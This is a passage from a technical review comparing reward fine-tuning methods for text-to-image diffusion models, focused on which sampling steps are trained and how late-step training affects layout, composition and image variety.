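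| 0.1 (late) | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The late step has nine times the weight of the early one, although both receive the same advantage. *TempFlow-GRPO* corrects this by multiplying each step's loss by the size of its added noise, which gives the product in the last column, $\Delta k$.

When steps are equally spaced in noise level, this correction only makes their weights equal, although He and colleagues describe it as giving priority to early steps. With a shift of 3.0, late steps still weigh more. In a ten-step run, the last step's scale term is about 22 times the second step's before the correction and about six times afterwards, because the last step covers a much larger part of the noise range.

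The nine-to-one ratio also may not apply to plain *Flow-GRPO*, because the average update depends on how $\epsilon$ and $A$ vary together. The derivation gives each step its own group of images that differ only in that step's noise. Dividing by the group's spread in reward then removes differences in how much each step affects the reward. In plain *Flow-GRPO*, the noise at all steps varies at once, and the program divides by one overall spread. The more noise a step adds, the more strongly that noise correlates with the advantage. For small amounts of noise, this cancels the scale term, so the average update is already proportional to $\Delta k$ times the reward's sensitivity at that step.

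The random part of the update doesn't cancel in this way and remains nine times larger at the late step. So in plain *Flow-GRPO*, the late steps mainly add more noise to the update and don't necessarily dominate its average direction. Reducing their weight makes training less noisy and gives the early steps more relative influence.

After 1,200 updates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the correction raised the GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.92. He et al. attribute a further gain of about 5 points to testing steps separately, and about 2 points to comparing only images that share a starting noise.

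### Adding randomness at one step

*TempFlow-GRPO* tests steps separately by branching. The sampler runs deterministically up to a chosen step, adds noise there, and then finishes deterministically. Images that share a starting noise can then differ only because of the noise added at that step, so differences in their reward can be credited to that noise. An ordinary reward model scores the finished images, so it doesn't have to score blurry previews.

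He et al. first used branching to measure how much each step affects the reward. For 200 prompts, they generated groups of 24 images, adding noise at only one step, and measured the spread of PickScore within each group. The spread was largest at steps 0 to 2 and close to zero at steps 6 to 8. Fan et al. found a similar pattern in a similar test, where noise at the first two steps changed the GenEval verdict most often.

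As in that test, part of the pattern comes from how much noise the sampler adds at each step. He and colleagues found that the spread in reward closely follows this amount. With ten steps and a shift of 3.0, *Flow-GRPO*'s formula adds about three times as much noise at step 1 as at step 8. That difference alone would not bring the spread close to zero at late steps, so the reward also seems less sensitive to noise there.

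A small spread in PickScore means that the images score about equally, though they may still differ. A changed letter on a sign, for example, might hardly affect the score. The test also varies the noise but keeps the weights fixed, so it shows where reinforcement learning has differences to learn from, but not how much training could change a late step.

### The case for early steps

*TempFlow-GRPO* reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 2,000 updates, while *Flow-GRPO* needed about 5,600. After 3,800 updates, *TempFlow-GRPO* scored 0.97 and *Flow-GRPO* scored 0.88. The gap was largest for object positions, at 0.99 and 0.83, but *Flow-GRPO* also reached 0.99 for positions by the end of its longer run. The advantage of *TempFlow-GRPO* is therefore mostly speed, at least on this test. Each update requires more computation because of the extra branches, but He and colleagues still report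 shorter training times overall.

Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo's image version, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, on the first 30% of the sampling steps, the last 40%, random selections of 30% and 60%, or all of them. The first 30% contributed disproportionately, but training only those steps gave worse results than training all of them. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model also needs training on late refinement.

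*CoCA*, short for contribution-based credit assignment, divides the final reward among the steps instead of giving each one the full amount. It measures how similar the noisy state is to the finished latent before and after each step, and gives a larger share to steps that raise the similarity more. In the resulting gradient, each step gets credit for its own share and the shares of all later steps, so the first step gets credit for the whole reward.

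With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liao and colleagues' method needed fewer scored images than DDPO and other baselines to reach a given reward, improving efficiency by 25% to 100%. On prompts outside the training set, its aesthetic score was 7.41, compared with 6.83 for DDPO and 5.63 for the untuned model. The gain was smaller over *DanceGRPO*, a stronger baseline. Adding *CoCA* raised the score only from 37.13 to 37.20 when HPSv2 was the sole reward, though the gain was 1.37 points when CLIP was a second reward.

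More emphasis on early steps isn't always better. Liao and colleagues also tried fixed weights proportional to the number of steps remaining, raised to a power $p$. With 50 steps, $p=0.5$ gives the first step about 7 times the weight of the last, and $p=1.5$ gives it about 350 times. Using $p=0.5$ helped slightly, but $p=1.5$ did worse.

It is less clear whether *CoCA* measures each step's contribution to the reward. If the image and the noise are equally large and unrelated, the similarity on the curved path equals $a_t$, the weight of the image in the mixture, which rises from 0 to 1 whatever the picture shows. However, Liao and colleagues found different patterns for different prompts, and they say the measure isn't causal. When they instead used changes in the reward of the one-step prediction, the aesthetic score on new prompts fell from 7.41 to 6.56, probably because the reward model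 scores unfinished images unreliably.

They also argue that dividing the reward among the steps leaves the average gradient unchanged, which is true if every step still gets credit for the total. Their proof for the version that drops earlier steps' shares wrongly assumes that each share depends only on past moves. The shares depend on the finished latent, and therefore on later noise as well.

### The case for the middle

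Yan and colleagues exclude the early and late sampling steps from training in *Do Less, Achieve More*. Their method, AdaScope, tracks the one-step prediction during sampling. It starts training once the prediction's CLIP match to the prompt changes steadily, and stops once the prediction's reward also changes steadily. On average, this trained steps 5.3 to 31.8, which would be from 11% to 64% of the way through a 50-step run.

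They make the early cut because the picture is so uncertain at the start that its final reward is a poor guide to whether a particular step was good. They make the late cut because the reward has almost stopped rising by then, and further training tends to exploit small details, which is a form of reward hacking.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding AdaScope to DDPO cut the time to reach a PickScore of 22 from 13.2 hours to 5.4 and raised image variety, measured with LPIPS, from 0.624 to 0.679. The results with other methods were less consistent. When Yan and colleagues added AdaScope to D3PO, the time to reach an aesthetic score of 7 fell from 19.7 hours to 13.5, but ImageReward also fell, from 0.89 to 0.76. AdaScope's changing window did better than a fixed window from step 5 to 32, which suggests that the best steps to train depend on the prompt.

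A related method, *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives each stage its own objective. The early stage gets a reward for moving far from the starting noise. The middle stage gets the preference reward and a bonus for exploring different predictions. The late stage gets a penalty for moving away from what the original model would have produced. Yan and Cheng are also joint lead authors of this method, so its results are not independent confirmation.

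They tested combinations of these objectives with PickScore as the preference reward:

| Stages with their own objective | Hours to PickScore 22.2 | CLIP match to prompt | Inception score (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.41 | 0.239 | 21.91 |
| Early | 9.27 | 0.238 | 22.04 |
| Middle | 8.95 | 0.239 | 22.61 |
| Early and middle | 6.81 | 0.241 | 23.49 |
| Middle and late | 7.69 | 0.244 | 22.19 |
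| All three | 6.59 | 0.244 | 23.92 |

The late objective saves little time when added to the other two, but it improves the match to the prompt. This fits the idea that optimizing the reward in late steps does some harm. The result is weaker evidence about where preference training works best, because the experiment changes the objectives as well as the steps. The early objective doesn't depend on the prompt, and the exploration bonus could help for reasons unrelated to timing.

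Yan and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian data, uncertainty about the finished image falls during sampling. This supports the order of the stages but doesn't show where one should end and the next begin.

### Moving windows

A third approach trains a few steps at a time and changes which ones during training. *MixGRPO* (2025) uses the random sampler inside a window of trained steps and the deterministic sampler outside it. The window can stay still, jump to a random position at each iteration, or move gradually from early to late steps. With 4 of 10 steps trained, *MixGRPO* beat *Flow-GRPO* by 2% to 3% and *DanceGRPO* by 4% to 11% on three preference scores, although the other two trained all 10.

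Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar had already used a sliding window with DDPO in Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (2024), mainly to keep the model's output varied. A moving window saves computation and reduces the number of random moves that share one reward. But it can still cover every sampling step by the end of training, so its success doesn't show that any particular steps are unnecessary.

### Do these results measure the same thing?

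| Method | What changes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DanceGRPO* | Which steps it trains | Reward during training | First 30% matter most, but all steps do better |
| *TempFlow-GRPO* | Weights and credit for each step | Updates to reach GenEval 0.95 | About 2,000, compared with 5,600 |
| *CoCA* | Each step's share of the reward | Scored images needed | 25% to 100% more efficient |
| *Do Less, Achieve More* | Where training starts and stops | Hours to PickScore 22 | 5.4, compared with 13.2 |
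| *Explore or Converge?* | Objective for each stage | Hours to PickScore 22.2 | 6.6, compared with 10.4 |
| *MixGRPO* | Position of a small window | Final preference scores | 2% to 3% above *Flow-GRPO* |

These measures can differ, because a step may strongly affect the picture and still be hard to learn from if later noise obscures its effect. This may well be true of the first few steps. Branching removes that later noise, which would explain why He and colleagues benefit from early steps that Yan and colleagues prefer to skip. The disagreement is also fairly narrow, since AdaScope skips only about the first five steps on average and still trains many early ones.

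Similarly, training the late steps may help raise HPSv2.1, which scores polished images higher, but may be harmful once the score has nearly stopped improving. Whether to train them therefore depends on the reward and on how long training lasts.

Most of these results also show little about how the images changed. In Xue and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *DanceGRPO* raised HPSv2.1 from 0.239 to 0.365. ReFL, which trains only late steps, reached 0.357, and DDPO reached 0.297. It would be hard to tell late-step training from training across the run by the score alone.

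Composition can also get worse when training covers steps from the whole sampling run. When Xue and colleagues tuned FLUX to HPSv2.1 alone, its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its score on GenEval, which tests composition, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. With CLIP as a second reward, GenEval rose to 0.687 instead. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, so the effect also depends on the starting model.

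A reward that checks content directly had a much clearer effect. *Flow-GRPO* raised the GenEval position score from 0.24 to 0.99. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to draw two, three or four objects, and its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On object types left out of training, the overall GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach composition that carries over to new requests, but the choice of reward seems to matter at least as much as the choice of steps.

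### Preference pairs at random noise levels

Diffusion-DPO, the standard preference-pair method, comes from Wallace, Dang and colleagues' *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For each pair, it picks a noise level at random and adds that much noise to the preferred image $x^w$ and the rejected image $x^l$. The tuned network's improvement over the frozen original is then

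$$g(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

Training lowers the loss

$$L=\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[\,g(x^w_t)-g(x^l_t)\,]}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. Each update trains one noise level per pair, and the gradient never passes from one sampling step to another.

Choosing noise levels uniformly in training doesn't spread the training examples evenly over the sampling steps. When a flow-matching model samples with a shift of 3.0, half of its steps start above a noise level of 0.75. A uniform choice between 0 and 1 is above 0.75 only a quarter of the time, so the early half of the sampling steps would get only a quarter of the training examples.

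Preference labels cause another problem because people compare finished images, but Diffusion-DPO applies their choice at every noise level. Suppose the prompt asks for a cat to the left of a dog. One image has the right layout but muddy fur, and the other has beautiful fur but puts the cat on the right. If someone prefers the second image for its fur, training at high noise levels still favours its wrong layout.

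Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) designed SPO (step-by-step preference optimization) to address this objection. At each step, SPO generates several candidate next states from the same noisy state. A preference model trained on noisy images picks a better and a worse candidate, and the diffusion model learns from that pair. Sampling then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Each label therefore applies to a single step, much as in branching. But the preference model has to judge unfinished images, and training a model to do this is notoriously difficult, according to He and colleagues.

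Diffusion-DPO and SPO raised PickScore only slightly in a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Do Less, Achieve More* reports 20.48 for the untuned model, 20.87 for Diffusion-DPO and 20.76 for SPO, compared with 21.79 for DDPO and 23.01 for DDPO with AdaScope. The last two trained on PickScore itself, so they had an advantage on this measure.

SPO also shows that a method can train steps throughout the sampling run and still aim mainly at appearance. To improve aesthetics, Liang, Yuan and colleagues compare candidates that start from the same state, because such candidates usually have nearly the same layout and differ in detail. This is less true in the first few steps, where the branching tests suggest that the noise added at a single step can still change what the picture shows.

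## Does training only the late steps leave layout and objects unchanged?

Training only the late steps often leaves the layout close to what the untuned model would have produced, but it can improve the number and combination of objects in an image and help a model draw an unusual action. The late-step methods tested so far have failed to make images mirror-symmetrical, which requires rearranging the whole picture. It is less clear whether late-step training moves objects, because the main studies score the finished images and don't measure how far each object has moved.

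### Mirror symmetry

The most striking evidence that late-step training can't change layout comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran their two-hour comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each of seven rewards. One reward was for low symmetry error, which is the average difference between each pixel and its mirror image, divided by the standard deviation of the pixel values:

$$e(I)=\frac{\text{mean}\,|I-\text{flip}(I)|}{\text{std}(I)}.$$

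The division stops the model from lowering the error by drawing a nearly blank image. Wu and colleagues also rewarded a good CLIP match so that the images would still follow their prompts.

| Method | Steps trained per update, out of 50 | HPSv2.1 × 100 (higher is better) | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | Last one | 39.0 | 0.765 |
| ReFL-10 | One of the last 10 | 39.2 | 0.751 |
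| ReFL-20 | One of the last 20 | 39.4 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 | 37.6 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | Last $K$, with $K$ random | 34.0 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | Five, evenly spaced | 40.6 | 0.055 |

The late-step methods came close to DRTune on HPSv2.1 but not on symmetry. If pixel values followed a normal distribution, an error of 0.75 would mean a correlation of about 0.56 between a picture and its mirror image, and DRTune's error of 0.055 would mean a correlation of 0.998. The table leaves out the untuned model, so it doesn't show whether the other methods reduced the error at all.

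Wu and colleagues call symmetry a "low-level" reward because a simple formula computes it from pixels. But mirror symmetry depends on where all the large shapes are, so when their abstract says that training early steps is crucial for low-level rewards, this need not mean that early steps control fine detail. Wu and colleagues explain DRTune's success by the link between early steps and global layout. The other reward computed directly from pixels favored images that lose little in JPEG compression. On that reward, ReFL-20 did nearly as well as DRTune, with an error of 0.0043 against 0.0038.

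AlignProp complicates the explanation, because its training reaches early steps and it still had the worst symmetry error. However, it also did worst on the other six rewards, which suggests that it had learned little in two hours. Its updates are slow, so it was probably further from its best result than the other methods were after the same computing time. ReFL and DRaFT-LV had clearly learned a lot by then, at least about human preferences, so their failure on symmetry is more informative than AlignProp's.

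Wu and colleagues also trained all the methods with the same settings. The learning rate was 0.00002, a tenth to a twentieth of what Clark and colleagues used for DRaFT, although Wu and colleagues trained a larger LoRA. A longer run or a higher rate might have lowered the late-step methods' symmetry errors. DRTune also differs from ReFL in more than the steps it reaches, so a test of DRTune restricted to late steps would also help.

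Symmetry is also an unusually strict test of layout. Moving a cat from the right of a dog to the left satisfies a position check, even if the placement is a little off. A symmetry error of 0.055 requires nearly every part of one half of the image to match the other. Failing the symmetry test therefore doesn't rule out smaller changes in composition.

### Composition scores on FLUX

In *LeapAlign*, Liang and colleagues tested composition more directly by tuning FLUX.1-dev on 50,000 GenEval-style prompts. Position and counting prompts made up 12 of every 17. The reward was HPSv2.1, so training did not use GenEval scores.

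In the reported comparison, ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept layouts similar to the untuned model's, while LeapAlign substantially changed the global structure. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so a stronger test would start the tuned and untuned models from the same noise and measure how far each object moved.

LeapAlign scored higher on GenEval when it trained steps across the full range than when it trained only those in the later half. This comparison is cleaner than one between different methods because both versions use the same two-step gradient and score the same kind of finished image. It shows that training the early steps helps, but it doesn't show that training only the late steps leaves layout and objects unchanged.

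The later half also includes more than the last few steps. Liang and colleagues define it as noise levels from 0 to 0.5, which would be the last 24% to 38% of the steps with FLUX's usual schedule shifts of 1.6 to 3.2. If they instead chose the later half by number of steps, training would include noise levels as high as 0.62 to 0.76, where some of the composition may still be undecided.

The scores of the late-step methods are the main evidence against the idea that late-step training leaves composition alone. These are percentages of images that passed:

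| GenEval category | Untuned FLUX | DRaFT-LV (last step) | ReFL (one of the last 11) | LeapAlign (any two steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 86.62 | 92.42 | 92.68 | 96.46 |
| Counting | 66.88 | 74.06 | 69.06 | 72.50 |
| Position | 19.50 | 24.00 | 26.75 | 30.25 |

ReFL gained 7.25 points on position, about two thirds of LeapAlign's gain. It also raised attribute binding, which tests whether each object has the requested colour, from 45.25 to 57.0, while LeapAlign reached 66.0. The overall score, averaged over the six categories, was 65.4 for the untuned model, 70.1 for ReFL, 71.0 for DRTune and 74.2 for LeapAlign. DRTune trains early steps but scored less than one point higher than ReFL.

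ReFL is a loose example of late-step training here because it trained one of the last 11 of 25 steps, which start from noise levels as high as about 0.56 to 0.72 at the usual shifts. DRaFT-LV is a stricter example because it trained only the last of 25 steps, which starts from a noise level of 0.06 to 0.12. It still gained 4.5 points on position and did slightly better than LeapAlign on counting.

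The position results come from 400 images, four for each of 100 prompts. ReFL raised the number of images that passed from 78 to 107. If the images were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 6 percentage points, so ReFL's gain is probably real but DRaFT-LV's might not be. A net change of 29 images is also compatible with the example pictures, because most layouts could still have stayed the same.

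The position score could also rise without any object moving. GenEval's detector has to recognise both objects before it can check where they are, so sharpening a half-formed object could turn a failure into a pass. The two-object scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. If ReFL's position score had risen only in proportion to its two-object score, it would have gone from 19.5 to 20.9, not 26.75. Better detection therefore seems to explain only part of the gain, although the position prompts may contain objects that are harder to recognise than those in the two-object prompts.

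The gain in attribute binding is weaker evidence about layout. A model can turn a green cup red without moving it, and late steps can still change local colour. The gain does show that the semantic content improved, because the prompt specified which object should have that colour.

### A second comparison reverses the ranking

LeapAlign uses its own versions of DRaFT-LV and DRTune, written from published pseudocode, and adapts ReFL's official code to FLUX. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* reports another comparison on FLUX.1-dev, in which a different team implemented all four methods. The team also used HPSv2.1 as the reward but trained on general prompts.

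| GenEval category | Untuned FLUX | DRaFT-LV | ReFL | DRTune | LeapAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 63.25 | 68.31 | 65.94 | 66.78 | 67.44 |
| Two objects | 76.52 | 86.36 | 77.27 | 80.56 | 84.09 |
| Counting | 70.31 | 75.00 | 71.88 | 72.81 | 72.19 |
| Position | 17.75 | 23.25 | 22.25 | 20.75 | 22.25 |
| Attribute binding | 40.25 | 50.00 | 47.75 | 51.50 | 49.50 |

DRaFT-LV now scored higher than both methods that train early steps, although it trains only the last step. Its score changed most in the two-object category, where it rose by almost 10 points, meaning that 39 more of the 396 images contained both requested objects. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of those objects may have been present but unrecognisable before tuning, but it is still hard to argue that last-step training leaves semantic content unchanged.

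The differences between methods are less certain. DRaFT-LV leads LeapAlign on position by one point, or four images. ReFL can train somewhat earlier steps than DRaFT-LV but gained less than one point in the two-object category, so training earlier steps didn't reliably help.

The baselines also differ, as the untuned model passed the two-object test 86.62% of the time in the first team's comparison and 76.52% in the second's. The first team generated images at 720 by 720 pixels with a guidance scale of 3.5, and the second used 512 by 512 pixels and a scale of 4.0. These differences in settings may explain much of the gap, which is as large as the biggest tuning gain in this category.

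Each team found that its own new method had the best overall score. In the second comparison, three new methods that train steps throughout the run scored 68.19, 68.75 and 69.88 overall. The highest position score among them was 27.25, four points above DRaFT-LV's. This is consistent with early-step training helping composition, but it doesn't explain why LeapAlign and DRTune, which can also train early steps, scored lower than DRaFT-LV.

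### Removing and adding objects

GenEval measures a side effect of tuning to a preference score. Several other experiments reward a change in the objects directly, and their results depend on knowing which steps the researchers trained:

| Experiment | Steps trained per update | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Book removal, ReFL-10 (Wu and colleagues) | One of the last 10 of 50 | Detector's book score is 0.0029 |
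| Book removal, DRaFT-LV (Wu and colleagues) | Last one | Detector's book score is 0.1024 |
| Book removal, AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | Last $K$, with $K$ random from 0 to 50 | Books disappear from the example images |
| Removing people or adding strawberries (Clark and colleagues) | Not stated | People disappear; strawberries multiply |
| Making a classifier label a mouse as a cat (Clark and colleagues) | Not stated | Texture changes; shape mostly stays |

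Wu and colleagues used prompts that named a concept followed by "and books", and trained the model to lower an object detector's highest confidence that the image contained a book. ReFL-20 reduced this score to 0.0021 and DRTune to 0.0001. The paper again gives no score for the untuned model, but AlignProp's 0.9266 is a rough guide to the score when training has little effect. ReFL-20 trains only one late step at a time, yet according to the detector it nearly removed an object named in the prompt.

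ReFL-10 never trained a step from the noisier part of the run. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard schedule, the earliest step ReFL-10 trained has about as much noise relative to image as a flow-matching state at $t=0.36$. In prompt-switching and activation-editing experiments, objects were mostly fixed before that point. Training only the late steps may still change objects, though, because all the steps share the same weights.

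However, a low detector score doesn't prove that the books are gone. The same detector provided the reward and the final measurement, so the model could have learned to draw books that the detector misses. Wu and colleagues show example images for symmetry and PickScore, but none for book removal. A second detector or a few human judgements would settle this with little extra work.

AlignProp's results can also depend heavily on the implementation. Books disappeared over the first ten epochs of Prabhudesai and colleagues' own training, but Wu and colleagues' version of the method left the book score at 0.93. Their failure to remove books is therefore weak evidence about what AlignProp can do with more training or better settings.

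Clark and colleagues' object experiments give clearer visual examples but less information about the training. In one, they asked for "a farmer market" and penalised detections of people. Most of the images had people in the background before tuning and contained only vegetables afterwards. In another, they asked for a bowl of fruit and rewarded detections of strawberries, and the bowls gradually filled with strawberries.

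These are large changes in semantic content, and adding strawberries also changes which objects are present. But Clark and colleagues don't state whether they backpropagated through one step, several or all 50. Their settings for small experiments include values for DRaFT-LV, but the same list covers several methods, so it doesn't show which one they used here. The people and strawberry results show that reward gradients can add or remove objects, but they don't show that gradients from the late steps alone can do so.

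The number of trained steps is also unknown for an experiment that might seem to support the texture-only view. Clark and colleagues tuned the model so that an image classifier would label pictures of a bear, a dog or a mouse as a cat. The animals gained cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes. They attribute this to the classifier, which responds more to texture than to shape. Once cat-like fur was enough to get the cat label, changing the shape could add little to the reward. The result would therefore not show whether late-step training can change shape, even if the number of trained steps were known.

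The book scores are harder to trust because a generator trained against a single recognition network can change that network's output while leaving the object recognisable to a person.

### A raccoon washing dishes

One of Clark and colleagues' examples definitely comes from training the last step alone. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV for about 20,000 updates on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score. The untuned model's images matched the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" less than half the time, while the tuned model's images almost always did.

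This is a change in the action and the relation between objects, which late sampling steps shouldn't normally be able to introduce. PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt into account, so training rewarded getting the action right. Training the last step can evidently be enough to make use of that reward. However, this is only one prompt, and the paper gives neither the number of images nor the rule for deciding whether an image was faithful.

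Prabhudesai and colleagues collected human votes that suggest the opposite. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and asked people which of two images better matched the prompt, collecting 500 responses for each comparison. People chose AlignProp over ReFL 65.0% of the time and over the untuned model 65.6% of the time. These rates are almost equal, which suggests that ReFL hardly improved the match to the prompt.

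If the formula that reward models use for win probabilities also holds for these votes, people would choose ReFL over the untuned model about 51% of the time. With 500 responses per comparison, the plausible range is roughly 44% to 57%. This range is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss, but not with an improvement as large as the raccoon example across most prompts.

The two results could both be right. The raccoon prompt may have been unusually easy to improve, since the untuned model could already draw it some of the time. Clark and colleagues also trained for a long time on several rewards, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their own version of ReFL with AlignProp on a single reward. They did not compare ReFL directly with the untuned model.

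### How far the images drift

In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) found that training the last step moved images further from the untuned model's than most other methods did, which suggests that late-step training does more than refine details. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared versions with similar scores on the training reward, which matters because a model that has trained harder has usually drifted more.

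Their own method, SERF, computes the reward gradient at a finished image, adds fresh noise to the image at several levels, and trains the network to shift its prediction in the direction of that gradient. It covers the whole noise range but trains low noise levels more often. These are the results after tuning to PickScore:

| Measure | Untuned | DRaFT-LV | SERF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.54 | 23.42 | 23.45 |
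| CLIP match to prompt | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| FID from the untuned model's images | – | 221 | 145 |
| Variety among images for one prompt | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

Passaro and colleagues computed the FID separately for each prompt and averaged the results. DRaFT-LV's FID varied by about 4 across three training seeds, so variation between runs does not explain the gap of 76. They also tried several learning rates for DRaFT-LV, so a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation. Tuning to HPSv2.1 gave the same pattern, with an FID of 193 for DRaFT-LV and 127 for SERF.

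FID compares features from an image classifier rather than measuring layout, so a strong change in style could increase it even if every object stayed in place. A shared style could also explain the lower variety, since it makes images more alike. The drop in CLIP match suggests that some content may have changed too, but heavy stylisation could also lower that score. Still, the results show that training only the last step can change a model's images a lot.

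The last step in this experiment was also fairly large, because Passaro and colleagues used only 10 sampling steps during training. With a shift of 3.0, it would have started from a noise level of 0.25.

With enough training, the images can converge in layout as well as style. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to increase the aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts, using methods including ReFL and DRaFT-LV. The images improved at first, but the models eventually collapsed to very similar high-scoring pictures. Different starting noises normally give different layouts, so many of those layouts must have changed for the pictures to become so similar.

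## Does late-step training also change how the model behaves at early steps?

Training only the late steps, or even just the last one, also changes how the model behaves at early steps, because every step uses the same weights. Researchers have tested this by switching between tuned and original weights partway through a run. When the early steps use the original weights, the tuning has less effect and images for the same prompt vary more.

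### How a late gradient reaches early steps

Take one layer of the network, which multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$. At a late step, backpropagation finds the direction $u$ in which the layer's output should move to raise the reward. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$W\;\to\;W+\eta\,u\,a_{\text{late}}^{\top}.$$

At an early step, the same layer receives a different input, $a_{\text{early}}$, and its output now changes by

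$$\eta\,u\,(a_{\text{late}}\cdot a_{\text{early}}).$$

The early output stays the same only if the two inputs are perpendicular. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the early output moves half as far as the late output and in the same direction.

*TimeStep Master* (2025) points out that an ordinary LoRA has the same problem. The network could in principle use its noise-level input to keep its behaviour at early steps unchanged, but a reward gradient from a late step does not push it to do so.

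Even weak transfer can matter, because its effects can add up over many steps. Suppose a run has 50 equal steps, and training shifts the velocity by some amount at the last step and by a tenth of that amount at each of the other 49. If the shifts all point the same way and later steps neither cancel nor magnify them, the other 49 steps together change the image 4.9 times as much as the last step does.

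These early changes are a side effect of late-step training. The gradient has no term for how an early change would affect the finished image, so an update that helps at the last step may not help at the first. This might explain why late-step methods did well on HPSv2.1 but failed to produce mirror symmetry in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Saturating the colours at almost any step could raise a preference score, but symmetry requires particular changes to the layout.

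### Switching the tuned weights on and off

Clark and colleagues tested which sampling steps the tuned weights affect, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a LoRA trained through only the last of 50 steps. They ran the original model for the first $50-M$ steps and switched the LoRA on for the last $M$, with $M$ set to 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. If training had changed the model's behavior only at the last step, using the LoRA for the last two steps would have given the same images as using it for all 50.

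The LoRA had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. With Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the last 10 steps start from a noise level of about 0.36 and the last 20 from about 0.54, whereas the only step that supplied gradients starts from at most about 0.12.

Given that test alone, the LoRA might work throughout the later part of the run but do nothing before it. Clark's team also ran the reverse test, using the LoRA for the first $M$ steps, with the same seven values of $M$, and the original weights for the rest. Early use improved the images. Their sampler was deterministic, so the images would not have changed if the LoRA had no effect at early steps.

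The evidence is a set of example images, with no reward scores for the different values of $M$, so the threshold of 10 to 20 steps is a judgement by eye. The images also don't show how much of the reward gain comes from each part of the run, or how much of the early effect is on layout and how much on style.

### Images that grow alike

Late-step training can make images for one prompt resemble each other in ways that the last steps alone could hardly cause. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned SDXL to PickScore with gradients from only the last of 25 steps. When prompted for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the original model varied the pose and the background, while the tuned model, given the same starting noises, produced almost no variation in either.

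In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL over its usual range, the last 10 of 40 steps. As the HPSv2.1 score rose, the faces became more alike and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

Jena and colleagues prove that a model with no limits on what it can learn gets the highest average reward by always generating the single best-scoring image for each prompt, so the objective itself favors less varied images. Late-step training also reduces the variety of poses, which shows that it changes more than texture. If it could change only texture, we would expect it only to settle on the best-scoring texture for each layout.

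Attempts to repair the reward have had little success. Clark and colleagues randomly disabled up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer during training, and the images still collapsed. According to Jena and colleagues, this happens because averaging over the disabled parts just creates another reward with its own best image. Clark's team also rewarded differences between images in a batch, which made the images more varied but overly stylised.

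A penalty for drifting from the original model helped less than scaling down the LoRA. Clark's team measured drift only at the last step, so the penalty did not directly discourage changes in behaviour at early steps. This may be one reason it helped less, though they did not test that explanation.

Training on steps from across the whole sampling run can also reduce variety. In *HyperAlign*, Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) generated 50 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and measured how different they looked with LPIPS. The average was 0.538 for the untuned model, 0.466 after *DanceGRPO* and 0.390 after *MixGRPO*. Some of the tuned models' images converged on one style or even one person. A loss of variety is therefore not enough to identify which steps a method trained.

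### Using the original model first

Sorokin and colleagues also tested how much variety returns when the original model starts the image and the tuned model finishes it, which they call combined generation. The table gives their results for models tuned to HPSv2.1. To measure variety, they used a vision network called DINO to extract features from five images for the same prompt, then averaged the differences between those features. FID is the distance from real photographs.

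| Model and method | Tuned weights act in | HPSv2.1 × 100 | ImageReward | Variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | All 40 steps | 37.80 | 1.163 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL after original model | Last 30 | 36.83 | 1.070 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL after original model | Last 10 | 37.00 | 1.178 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL, ReFL | All 40 steps | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
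| SDXL, ReFL after original model | Last 20 | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL after original model | Last 5 | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the tuned weights in just the first 10 steps raised variety by 28%. ReFL's gradients came only from much later steps, so this is good numerical evidence that late-step training had changed early behaviour. The table leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether variety fully recovered.

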